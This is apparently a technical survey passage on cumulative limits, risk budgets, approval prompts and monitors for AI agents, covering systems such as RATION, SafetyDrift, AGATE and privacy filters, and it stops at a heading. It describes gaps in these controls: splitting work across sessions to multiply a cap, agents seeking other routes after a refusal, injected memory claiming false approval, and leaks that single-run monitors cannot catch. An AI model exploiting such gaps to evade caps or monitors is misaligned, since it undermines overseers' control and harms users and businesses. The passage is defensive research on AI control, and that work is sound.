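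The gateway also prevents the race between two agents within a session. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that the gateway handles only one authorisation request at a time per session, and therefore recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible. But narrow sessions weaken the cap. If a customer splits a job into ten sessions with a $3,000 limit each, the agents can transfer almost $30,000 in total.

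Rate limits can apply to a caller across all sessions, so a new session does not reset them. But the gateway lets requests through if the rate-limit service is unavailable. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* advises customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. Token use can also temporarily exceed its limit, because the gateway can count the tokens actually used only after the model responds.

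### How to choose a limit, and what it costs

A limit based on past behaviour will sometimes stop normal work. By definition, about 5% of ordinary runs exceed a threshold at the 95th percentile. RATION has three such thresholds, so it could interrupt up to 15% of ordinary runs. Each interruption is minor, since the agent can propose the call again. If the same thresholds were hard limits, many of those tasks would fail.

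The exact percentile made little difference in RATION's tests. Du and colleagues tried the 80th percentile, the 95th and the maximum, and the share of attacks that succeeded changed by less than half a percentage point. The level of a hard limit could still matter, because RATION's other controls had already stopped most attacks and the agent could always get past a behavioural threshold by repeating its request.

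The choice of past runs matters more. When the researchers built the policies from artificial requests, protection stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 48% of the ordinary ASB tasks, down from 80%. A probable cause is that RATION blocks any tool missing from its list of permitted tools.

AgentCap's developers write its policies by hand, and its stricter rules block more useful work. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 3 to 7 percentage points on the AgentDojo benchmark and by 6 to 12 points on InjecAgent.

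An agent can recover some of this lost work if it learns why a call failed. In a test of CapLease on 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 when they received no detailed reason for a refusal. They completed 37 with structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the reason to make a new plan.

Designers must also decide whether a failed attempt counts against the budget. Agenra counts failures, so a brief fault in the mail server can use up an agent's only permitted email. Dyad restores the budget after a failure, which is more convenient but risky if an action that seemed to fail had actually succeeded. CapLease avoids most of this problem because a retry with the same key counts as the same execution. Where a service does not support such keys, counting any attempt whose result is unknown is safer, especially if the action is irreversible.

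The checks are rarely too slow to use. CapLease's steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and each of AgentCap's took less than 0.2 milliseconds. However, RATION used about a third more tokens than an undefended agent in the telecom tests, partly because a language model has to write each policy.

AgentCore also lets a customer test a limit first, in a mode that records a temporal policy's decisions without enforcing them. Suppose a shop runs this mode for a month and finds that legitimate refunds stay below $2,500 on 95% of days and never exceed $4,000. It could ask a person to confirm further refunds once the day's total passes $2,500, and block them once it reaches $5,000. A person would have to step in on one or two days a month, and a misbehaving agent could lose at most $5,000 a day, provided all its sessions share one total.

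## Estimating accumulated risk, and what an agent should fall back to

A running total needs a unit, such as dollars or deleted files, but different harms often have no unit in common. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) imagine an agent that leaks credentials, sends money to the wrong place and breaks a compliance rule in one session. They argue that there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into dollars. One solution is to keep a separate total for each quantity, as RATION does. Another is to estimate how likely the agent is to cause serious harm and limit that risk instead.

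### Risk per step over a long run

Suppose that every step has the same chance *h* of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful step in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ.

If *h* is 0.1%, the accumulated risk over 1,000 steps is about 63%. To keep it at 1%, *h* would have to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

Nagaraj and Lee use this formula. When *h* is small, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the chance of harm, although they state that it more than doubles it. If the chance over *T* steps is *p*, the chance over 2*T* steps is 2*p* − *p*², because a run with harm in both halves counts only once.

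| Steps, at 0.1% each | Chance of at least one harmful step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.996% |
| 20 | 1.981% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% |

Doubling the number of steps can more than double the chance of harm if the risk per step rises during the run. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) allows for this by defining the risk at each safety-critical opportunity given everything that happened before it. If *h* is 0.1% for the first ten steps and 0.3% for the next ten, the chance of harm rises from 1.0% after ten steps to 3.9% after twenty. Such a rise in risk per step is plausible for an agent that loses its original instructions as its input grows, as Summer Yue's email agent apparently did.

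Measuring *h* takes a lot of data. An agent with a 0.1% risk per step has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 steps without harm, so a developer needs about 3,000 harmless steps to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%. For a limit of 0.001%, the developer needs about 300,000. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites two studies that estimated the risk per step of one behaviour from tens of thousands of test runs. Records of real incidents seldom include the data on individual attempts required for such an estimate.

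### SafetyDrift: predicting a violation from the agent's state

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, estimate the risk from what the agent has already done. They describe an agent's state by three properties:

- **Data exposure** is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed: none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials.
- **Tool escalation** is the most powerful kind of tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network.
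- **Reversibility** is whether its actions are fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible.

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states. Data exposure and tool escalation can rise but not fall during a run, while reversibility depends only on the latest action. Twelve rules sort the states into five risk levels, which are safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Only two states count as violated. In both, the agent has seen sensitive data or credentials, has used the network, and then does something irreversible.

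Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and send it to the team. The agent first searches an internal database, and the risk level is "safe". It then reads customers' emails, which contain personal details, and the level rises to "mild". The level stays there when the agent saves the details in a file, but goes straight to "violated" when it emails the summary.

The researchers treat each run as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. They collected 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. To fit the model, they counted how often the agent moved from each risk level to each other level in 285 of these runs. The 2,375 moves they counted were too few to fit a model of all 60 states well, so the fitted model has only the five risk levels.

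| Current level | Next: safe | Next: mild | Next: elevated | Next: critical | Next: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An agent in the mild state has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step. It also has about a 10% chance of staying in mild and then committing a violation on the second step (74% × 13%), and about a 1% chance of moving to elevated and then committing one. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore about 24%. The same calculation for five steps gives 46% from mild but only 30% from critical. Mild appears riskier than critical because the table mixes different kinds of task, and mild states were common in communication tasks, where violations were frequent. The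 researchers therefore fitted a separate model for each kind of task. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85% from mild and 97% from elevated. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from every state.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs indefinitely without supervision, because in their model the risk level never falls and every level leads to the "violated" state sooner or later. The formula with a constant *h* leads to the same conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

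Their monitor works out the state that a proposed action would lead to, looks up the chance of a violation within a set number of steps, and intervenes if that chance is too high. They tested it on the other 72 runs, of which 38 contained a violation. It detected 36 of them (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs.

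These results are weaker than they look, because the monitor may have learned little beyond which kinds of task are risky. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157 runs. If the test runs had the same proportions, they included about 20 communication and 20 data-handling runs. A rule that flagged all 40 before the first step, regardless of the agent's behaviour, would also have caught 36 of the 38 violations, with four false alarms.

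The researchers also labelled the violations with the same tool classification that the monitor uses. That classification shows that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any, so some of the "violations" may have been harmless, as Dhodapkar and Pishori point out.

SafetyDrift also records extremes rather than amounts. An agent that has issued 800 refunds can be in the same state as an agent that has issued one, so SafetyDrift would have to work alongside a cumulative cap.

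### A toll on each action

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes keeping a running total of risk. Each action with outside consequences uses up part of a fixed budget. The amount used, called the toll, is the risk if the agent takes the action minus the risk if it takes a safe default instead. The safe default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is to log the proposed deletion. A contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the operator cannot choose whichever one makes the toll smallest.

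Chen's main measure of risk gives extra weight to large losses. It averages e^(γ × loss) over the possible outcomes, takes the natural logarithm and divides by γ, which sets how much extra weight large losses get. Suppose sending an email has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, and saving it as a draft has no chance of causing one. The average loss from sending the email is $10, but with γ at 0.005 per dollar, its toll under this measure is about $181.

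Chen requires the measure to be consistent over time. If one plan will look at least as risky as another whatever happens tomorrow, it must not look safer today. Some common measures fail this test. Suppose a system defines risk as the smallest loss that an agent has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. The agent must choose between two plans, and there is a 50% chance that a server will be busy tomorrow. If the server is idle, neither plan loses anything. If it is busy, plan A has a 9% chance of losing $1,000 and plan B loses $500 for certain, so plan A's measured risk will be $1,000 and plan B's will be $500. But today plan A has only a 4.5% chance of any loss, so its measured risk is zero, while plan B's is $500. A budget that deducted the risk measured today would let the agent start plan A without using any of the budget.

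Chen avoids this by working backwards. The system assesses the risk at the last step and treats the result as the loss to assess at the step before. Working backwards is not enough if the measure ignores small chances. With the 5% rule, 20 steps that each have a 4% chance of disaster would each score zero, although the chance of at least one disaster is 56%. Chen's measure counts every possible loss, however unlikely.

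Exact tolls are hard to calculate, so the system makes a cautious upper estimate for each action, allows the action only if the remaining budget covers that estimate, and then deducts it. If no estimate is lower than the true toll, the true tolls cannot add up to more than the budget. But estimates based on past data can become unreliable if the agent changes its behaviour in response to the tolls.

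Splitting an action into smaller ones does not reduce the toll, as long as the system adds up the exposure for the same customer and period. Chen (2026) tested this in *Insuring Every Action* with a toll of 1.5 units for every dollar above $50. The toll on a $500 refund is 675 units. For ten $50 coupons, the toll is zero on the first and 75 units on each of the others, which also totals 675. But an agent with a budget of 500 units could still issue seven coupons before running out. Chen's system therefore calculates the toll for the whole set before any coupon goes out, which works only if the later coupons are known in advance.

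*Insuring Every Action* also contains the main tests of the toll. In a simulation of five customer-service cases, the average loss was $302 without a limit. A budget of 400 units cut it to $52 while allowing 63% of the agent's actions, weighted by their importance. In a live test, three language models worked on two database tasks, five times each. With a budget of 500 units, none of the 30 runs caused a loss. But the toll for deleting the important table in one task was about 6,400 units, so a budget of 500 could never have allowed it. With 6,500 units, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs, and the third did so in two.

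A serious weakness of a single budget is that an agent that needs 6,500 units for many small, legitimate changes can use them all on one disastrous action. A separate ban on deleting important tables would prevent this. Nagaraj and Lee's objection also applies, because a toll on both leaked data and misdirected payments has to convert them into the same unit, which requires a value judgement.

### What to do at the limit

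Any limit needs a rule for what happens when the agent reaches it. *CASEL* (2026) offers six responses before each tool call: act, verify, try the action in an isolated copy, ask for clarification, ask for approval, or abstain. The safe choice depends on what the agent has left unfinished.

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 1,000,000 customer records to a new database. It copies 1,000 records at a time and then deletes them from the old database, which the website uses until the move is complete. After 600,000 records, the agent reaches its cap on deletions, and 600,000 customers can no longer log in. Keeping all the old records until the end would have avoided this, but agents do not always plan so carefully.

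Refusing the next deletion leaves those customers locked out. Refusal works well for the refund agent because 20 completed refunds leave nothing half done. For the migration, the system should compare the whole job with the cap before the first batch, and refuse to start if the job would exceed it.

An agent may also keep trying after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that refused agents look for another route. In Chen's live test, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 more risky actions on average after the first refusal. A limit on deletions should therefore cover every tool that can delete records.

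The system can also defer the action, suspending it until more information arrives. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) recommends this when an agent starts to replace login credentials outside the usual maintenance hours, since the change may be legitimate. Deferring is unsafe when waiting does harm. While the migration waits, customers stay locked out, and a program that has reserved the database for its own use may block everyone else. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial plants, accepts "hold" as a valid response but also checks for unsafe delay. A deferred action needs a deadline and a plan for what to do when it passes.

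A read-only agent can investigate the problem but not repair it. It may not even be able to release the database for others to use. Making the whole database read-only would keep the old and new copies from drifting further apart, but the shop could not take orders. Reading also carries risk, because the agent may see confidential data and later send it to someone. Chen gives reading a separate budget for this reason.

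Safe defaults such as drafts and log entries are useful when nothing else depends on the action they replace. Suppose that during the migration the system writes a log entry instead of copying batch 601, but still lets the agent delete that batch from the old database. The shop then loses 1,000 records. The system should treat the copy and the deletion as one action, and tell the agent when it has substituted a default.

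Some harmless actions should stay available even when the agent has no authority left. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a robot controller that rejects ordinary commands when its safety check fails, but still allows a short list of emergency actions, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position and asking for help. Each action has its own conditions because stopping, for example, is not safe everywhere. Similarly, the backup in Simplex must be able to recover from the current state. For the migration, the list could include showing customers a maintenance page and alerting an engineer.

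### Why undoing often fails

Databases can group changes into a transaction, which either completes in full or changes nothing. If the whole migration were one transaction, cancelling it would restore every record. But the agent has already completed 600 separate batches. To reverse them, it must copy 600,000 records back and delete them from the new database, which the cap on deletions would block. The cap should therefore reserve part of the allowance for repairs, as a recovery margin. The agent could instead restore a backup from before the migration, but that would erase any orders customers have placed since.

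Emails and payments are harder to undo because other people control the result. A sent email is on somebody else's server, and the recipient may have read or forwarded it. Sending a correction doesn't remove the original. To reverse a payment, the sender usually needs help from the bank or the recipient, and the recipient may have spent the money. Even if the payment is refunded in full, the payer may already have missed a bill because the money was gone.

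Nagaraj and Lee express the chance of recovery as the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it. If these are 90% and 80%, the chance of recovery is 72%. An attacker can lower both by hiding the evidence and moving quickly. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that if no reviewer can intercept an action, no amount of detection or repair can satisfy a strict limit on irreversible harm. A system can sometimes make interception possible by holding emails and payments for ten minutes before sending them, but this helps only if a person or program checks them in that time.

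### Asking a person

People can weigh circumstances that no rule anticipated, but after many prompts they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of those commands are probably safe.

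A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. The website Hyrax, citing Anthropic's data, reports that human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 such commands, while an automated classifier blocked 937. People also got worse at catching them during a session. The last column assumes that each decision is independent.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Average number approved before the first block |
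|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | about 17% | about 5 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | about 19 |
| Automated classifier | 89% | about 0.1 |

The last column probably overstates the classifier's performance when an agent repeats the same action, because a classifier that misses a command once is likely to miss it again. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour automated review, which it was making the default. But these two factors are unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

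People make mistakes in short sessions too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

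The second group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so cutting the number of prompts does not by itself make people more careful. Perhaps some trusted the system more because they had set its rules. The comparison is also imperfect, because people in that group saw only the actions their own rules had not settled. And since the assistant was imaginary, approving a $12 insurance policy cost them nothing.

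Outside the laboratory, many users do not review agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run an installation script does not show what the script contains.

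Designers can reduce the burden by asking only when a person can usefully decide. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a small model to choose whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse, so that users do not have to reject clearly dangerous actions themselves. Asking about larger decisions may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. In the migration, a person is more likely to notice a problem in the plan to delete records during the move than in the request to delete batch 601.

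The content of the prompt also matters. Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt that stated the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps. With this prompt, people approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, ten fewer than with the full log, which contained the same facts. Their median decision was about five seconds faster. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference in approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user can recover from the action.

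A well-chosen cumulative cap rarely triggers a request for approval, which is an advantage over routine prompts. In the migration, the request could show the engineer that 600,000 customers are locked out, and that finishing requires 400,000 more deletions while reversing requires 600,000. The engineer could then choose to finish, reverse or wait. If nobody answers within a few minutes, the system should show the maintenance page and keep trying to reach someone. It should not treat silence as approval or let the agent raise its own cap by claiming the work is urgent.

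## Harmful wholes made of permitted parts: what a running total cannot see

A running total adds up effects of one kind, so it can miss a harm that comes from combining different actions. An agent that reads one confidential file and sends one email adds little to any total, yet the email may contain the file. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) call such a case a compositional authorization failure, in which every action passes its own check but the actions together break the user's policy. A cumulative cap can prevent some of these failures. Others can be detected only by comparing two runs of the agent.

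### The scheduling assistant

A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The assistant may therefore base the times it offers on whether the user is free, but not on why the user is busy.

Pandey and colleagues compare two versions of the user's calendar with the same free slots. When one of the busy slots is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10, and when it is a confidential interview, the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are accurate, and neither mentions the interview. But a colleague who knew the assistant's habits could infer from the second offer that the calendar contained something unusual. Both runs have the same number of messages, recipients and offered slots, so any running total would be the same for both.

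### Five rules and a ladder of monitors

The policy in *Local Allow, Global Deny* has five parts, and a run must satisfy all of them:

- Intent: the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- Purpose: what the agent discloses depends only on information that the task's purpose allows it to use.
- Provenance: the agent's outputs do not draw on untrusted or separated sources in forbidden ways.
- Consent: the agent's disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both one by one and in total.
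- Delegation: the agent uses authority received from someone else only after checking that it still holds.

The researchers divide violations into eight kinds and rank monitors so that each one observes everything the monitor below it observes, and something more.

| Level | What the monitor also observes | What it can newly detect |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing beyond a black box | Nothing |
| P1 | An estimate of the user's intent | Actions outside the task |
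| P2 | Labels on data and on the purpose | Use of data labelled for another purpose |
| P3 | Where each piece of data came from | Data from a forbidden source |
| P4 | The user's consent to each action | A single disclosure without consent |
| P5 | Delegated authority and its renewal | Use of authority that nobody rechecked |
| P5+ | A running record of intent and consent | Disclosures that together exceed consent |
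| P6 | Transfers of data between domains | Labelled data reaching an output, with some false alarms |
| P7 | Other runs of the same task | Disclosures that depend on forbidden information |

A cumulative cap on disclosure belongs at P5+, while the scheduling leak needs P7. If the user agrees to reveal at most five busy slots a week, a monitor can enforce the cap by counting the slots the assistant has revealed and blocking the sixth. It doesn't need information about what the assistant would have done with a different calendar.

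Pandey and colleagues also placed six published safeguards on the ladder. Human approval of each tool call covers none of the eight kinds of violation. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which track labelled information as it moves through an agent, cover seven. None of the six compares two runs. They judged each safeguard by its published design without running the software, so bugs could make the real coverage worse. The order of the middle levels reflects how they divided up the violations.

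### Why one run cannot prove a leak

The purpose rule requires that two runs with the same request and the same authorised information produce disclosures that match in every respect the policy covers. For the scheduling assistant, the authorised information is which slots are free.

Suppose a monitor checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm by flagging a run that obeys the rule. The purpose rule restricts only pairs of runs. A single run can be paired only with itself, and it always matches itself, so every run obeys the rule when taken alone. The monitor can therefore never flag a run, and it misses every violation of the purpose rule, however sophisticated it is and however much it records about each run.

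The proof is short because the result follows mostly from the definitions. Under these definitions, any flag on a run that breaks no rule by itself is a false alarm, which is stricter than the everyday meaning. If the assistant's log records that it chose slot 11 because of the interview, most people would want a monitor to flag that run, but the flag would still count as a false alarm. Monitors that look at single runs can therefore still be useful, but they have to act on suspicion and will sometimes be wrong.

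If we accept false alarms, a monitor can catch leaks that it otherwise could not. The simplest cautious monitor blocks every reply once the assistant has read why the user is busy. Suppose the assistant reads the full calendar in 1,000 runs, and the hidden reason changes its offer in 20 of them. This monitor blocks all 20 leaks and 980 harmless replies. A more selective monitor might flag only the 100 runs in which the calendar contains an entry marked confidential. If those runs include 18 of the 20 leaks, a person has to review all 100 to find them, and the other two leaks get through.

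Pandey and colleagues list two ways to detect leaks without this drawback. Developers can test the assistant in advance on pairs of calendars that differ only in the hidden reasons, or a monitor can compare runs while the assistant is in use. A third approach prevents the leak by having the assistant write its reply from the authorised information alone. An assistant that receives only a list of free slots cannot let the interview affect its offer. This seems the best choice for arranging a meeting, although the assistant then can't do helpful things such as leaving the user half an hour to recover after the interview.

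Randomness makes the comparison harder. A language model may give different answers to the same request, and an assistant that chose between free slots at random would break the strict purpose rule without revealing anything. For such an agent, testers should check whether the hidden reason changes the probability of each offer. One run can't show this, because a careful assistant and a leaky one may both offer slot 11, and more runs give only statistical evidence. If the interview raises the chance of slot 11 from 50% to 60%, testers need about 390 runs with each calendar for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it raises the chance to only 51%, they need about 39,000.

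### Nine judges and three agents

Pandey and colleagues tested whether real models have this blind spot by asking nine language models to act as monitors. They wrote ten versions of the scheduling example and ran each one three times.

| What the models reviewed | Times they objected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The leaking runs, one action at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Harmless runs, one action at a time | 0 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
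| An obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| Both runs of a leaking pair together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

All the models caught the obvious violation every time, so they were not simply lenient. Kimi-K2.6 also objected to a harmless run, so its three objections to the leaking runs probably reflect general caution. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the reported results cover only pairs that broke the rule, and a model that objected to every pair would also have scored 30.

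A second experiment tested the kind of violation that a running total can catch. An agent based on the model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable by itself but the disclosures together could exceed what the user had consented to. With no guard, the agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked the total disclosed reduced this to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

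The absence of failures with the guard is unsurprising, because the guard refuses exactly what the experiment counts as a failure. The researchers treat this result as a check that the guard works as designed. The absence of false alarms is more informative, but with 60 runs in each of the two harmless groups, the true false-alarm rate in either could still be as high as 4.9%. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the danger depends on the model as well as the permissions.

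Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no violations in any of the three tests. It ignored an instruction hidden in a document in all 10 attempts at the first test and stayed within narrow consent in all 10 attempts at the second. In 80 runs of the scheduling task, the hidden reason did not affect which slots it offered. With samples this small, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% in each of the first two tests and 3.7% in the third, at 95% confidence.

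The researchers' first analysis of the scheduling runs appeared to show a leak, and the result was stable when they repeated it. When they read the raw replies, they found that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their program had counted a difference in wording as a leak. Comparing runs therefore works only if someone first decides which differences matter.

### Rules about the path so far

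A monitor can detect many harmful combinations within one run if it records more than amounts. In the framework of Kaptein and colleagues, each rule gives a proposed action a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the action would break the rule. One rule uses the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. If that data is at level 3 out of 4, any message to an outsider scores 0.75, while reading more files scores 0. Another rule's score rises with the number of steps taken, reaching 0.25 after 50 of a permitted 200 steps.

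The framework then combines the scores into the chance of breaking at least one rule:

1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.81.

Depending on the result, the system lets the action through, pauses to ask a person, or blocks it and ends the task. The calculation assumes the rules are independent, so twenty rules that each score 5% combine to 64%, even if all twenty detect the same small risk. An organisation that keeps adding rules may therefore end up blocking ordinary work.

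Some of the rules need a record shared between agents. Suppose a bank keeps its advisers' knowledge of a pending takeover away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about the takeover and then asks a trading agent for help. Each agent stays within its own permissions, and a total for either one would look normal. If a shared record shows that the advisory agent has read about the takeover, the system can block it from contacting the trading agent.

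Kaptein and colleagues also propose a risk budget for all of an organisation's agents. A budget of 0.1 means the organisation accepts an expected 0.1 violations among the tasks finishing at any moment. This doesn't limit the total risk over time. If a new set of tasks replaces the old one every hour and always uses the whole budget, the organisation should expect 2.4 violations a day, or almost 900 a year. The budget also counts only the score of each task's last step. An email that scored 0.75 in the middle of a task uses none of the budget if the last step scores zero, whereas Chen's toll would have applied when the agent sent the email.

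The framework has no experimental results. In the one implementation that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has calibrated them against real violations, so an organisation cannot yet know what a budget of 0.1 means in practice. The shared record would not reveal the scheduling leak either, because it stores items such as the highest sensitivity level reached, which could be the same for both calendars. SafetyDrift's risk states also describe one run and have the same limitation.

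### AGATE: who gave permission, and where the data came from

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates who authorised an action from where the data in it came from, two questions that a permission check often merges. For example, permission to read a password does not include permission to email it.

In one AGATE test scenario, a file in the agent's memory falsely stated that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. AGATE refused the refund when the operator had allowed no tools in advance, because nothing the agent reads can create permission. Only the operator's settings or an approval that the surrounding software records can do that.

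AGATE stores each permission as a grant, which can have an expiry time, a number of uses, a maximum amount per call and a maximum total. It deducts from the grant before the tool runs. If a grant limits amounts and AGATE cannot determine how much a request would spend, the grant does not cover the request. By default, a user's approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses of exactly the same request. AGATE also uses a separate ledger to detect repeated operations on the same target and requires fresh approval for them, so a three-use grant should not let an agent pay the same refund three times without further approval.

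But each grant has its own total, and no overall budget connects them, much as RATION's totals each cover only one task.

Zhang and colleagues tested AGATE on 12 scenarios involving business tools such as refunds and email, with three different settings.

| Tools the operator allowed in advance | Refusals for lack of permission | Refusals because of the data or file path |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 5 | 23 |
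| Only those each scenario needed | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

With no tools allowed in advance, AGATE refused more requests for lack of permission and fewer because of their data. These figures do not show how many attacks AGATE prevented, because one run can produce several refusals. In one scenario, where deletion was simulated, AGATE refused a request connected with permanently deleting email, but a later deletion request got through.

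The data checks also interfere with normal work. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE refused at least one action. Of the eight refusals, five blocked legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two came from confusing files with similar names, and only one correctly applied the data rule. The researchers did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result.

Zhang and colleagues want AGATE to return the same verdict on a harm however an agent divides it into steps, a property they call decomposition invariance. A cumulative cap has this property for payments, but for harms made of different kinds of action, they describe it as a research objective. Their experiments did not test split requests or expired grants, so AGATE's limits on amounts are a sensible design, but there is no evidence yet that they work.

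### Differential privacy: a running total with a proof

For some disclosures, a running total can bound what an observer learns, no matter how varied the questions are. The method, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can affect what a program releases.

As Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, define it, a randomised program *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two databases *x* and *x*′ that differ in one entry, and every set *S* of possible outputs,

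P[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

ε limits the privacy loss, and δ is roughly the small chance allowed for a loss much worse than ε. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with a certain disease and adds random noise that averages about 10 in size. With the right kind of noise, ε is 0.1 and δ is zero. Changing one patient's record then makes any published figure at most about 10.5% more likely, so the figure is weak evidence about that patient.

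Like the purpose rule for the scheduling assistant, this definition compares two cases. But the proof covers every possible pair of databases in advance, so nobody has to compare runs while the program is working. A monitor only has to add up the ε values. The maximum total the data's owner allows is called the privacy budget.

Simple composition adds the losses. After 100 queries at ε = 0.1 each, the total is at most 10. Advanced composition gives a lower bound on the same queries in exchange for a small failure allowance. For *k* queries with the same ε, and no failure allowance of their own, the total is at most

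*k*ε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)).

With 100 queries and a failure allowance of 0.00001, the first part is about 1.05 and the second about 4.80, so the total is about 5.9. This is lower than the bound from simple addition because the noise makes some answers point toward the truth about a person and others away from it, and these partly cancel out. Simple addition counts every answer as if it revealed as much as possible.

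| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Simple composition | Advanced composition, δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

Both bounds are valid, so the data's owner can use whichever is lower. Simple addition gives the lower bound for up to 28 queries at this ε. For 100 queries, even the lower bound of 5.9 is not strong protection, since a change to one person's record can make some outputs about 350 times as likely. With ten times as much noise on each answer, ε is 0.01 per query, and the bounds for 100 queries fall to 1 and about 0.5.

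### Filters that stop answering

Under the older composition theorems, an analyst could choose each question after seeing the previous answers, but had to fix the number of questions and the ε of each beforehand. Analysts rarely work like that. They may keep asking until they find something interesting, or use a larger ε to get a more exact answer when a rough one looks promising.

Rogers and colleagues therefore introduced the privacy filter, which stops the analysis before the total exceeds the budget. If losses are simply added, a filter with a budget of 1 could answer three queries at 0.3 each, then would refuse a fourth at 0.3 but could still answer one at 0.1. They proved that the total loss stays within the budget even if the analyst chooses both the questions and their ε values in response to earlier answers. Like Khan's spending counter, the filter is a cumulative cap that is checked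 before each action, but it limits what someone can learn.

Rogers and colleagues showed that the better formula, advanced composition, does not always give a valid bound when applied directly to ε values chosen along the way. They built a valid filter with a somewhat weaker limit. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) closed most of the gap with filters that match advanced composition, including its constants. According to *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026), the state of the art uses a related measure called Rényi differential privacy, which also allows simple and tight filters.

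Even a filter with more exact accounting, which tracks the full range of possible losses from each query instead of a single number, can fail to keep the real loss within budget. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an analyst who adapts to earlier answers can sometimes push the loss over the limit. For the common (ε, δ) version, the paper proves that the excess is limited to a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds. With simple addition and no failure allowance, adapting gives the analyst no advantage.

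### Apple's daily renewal

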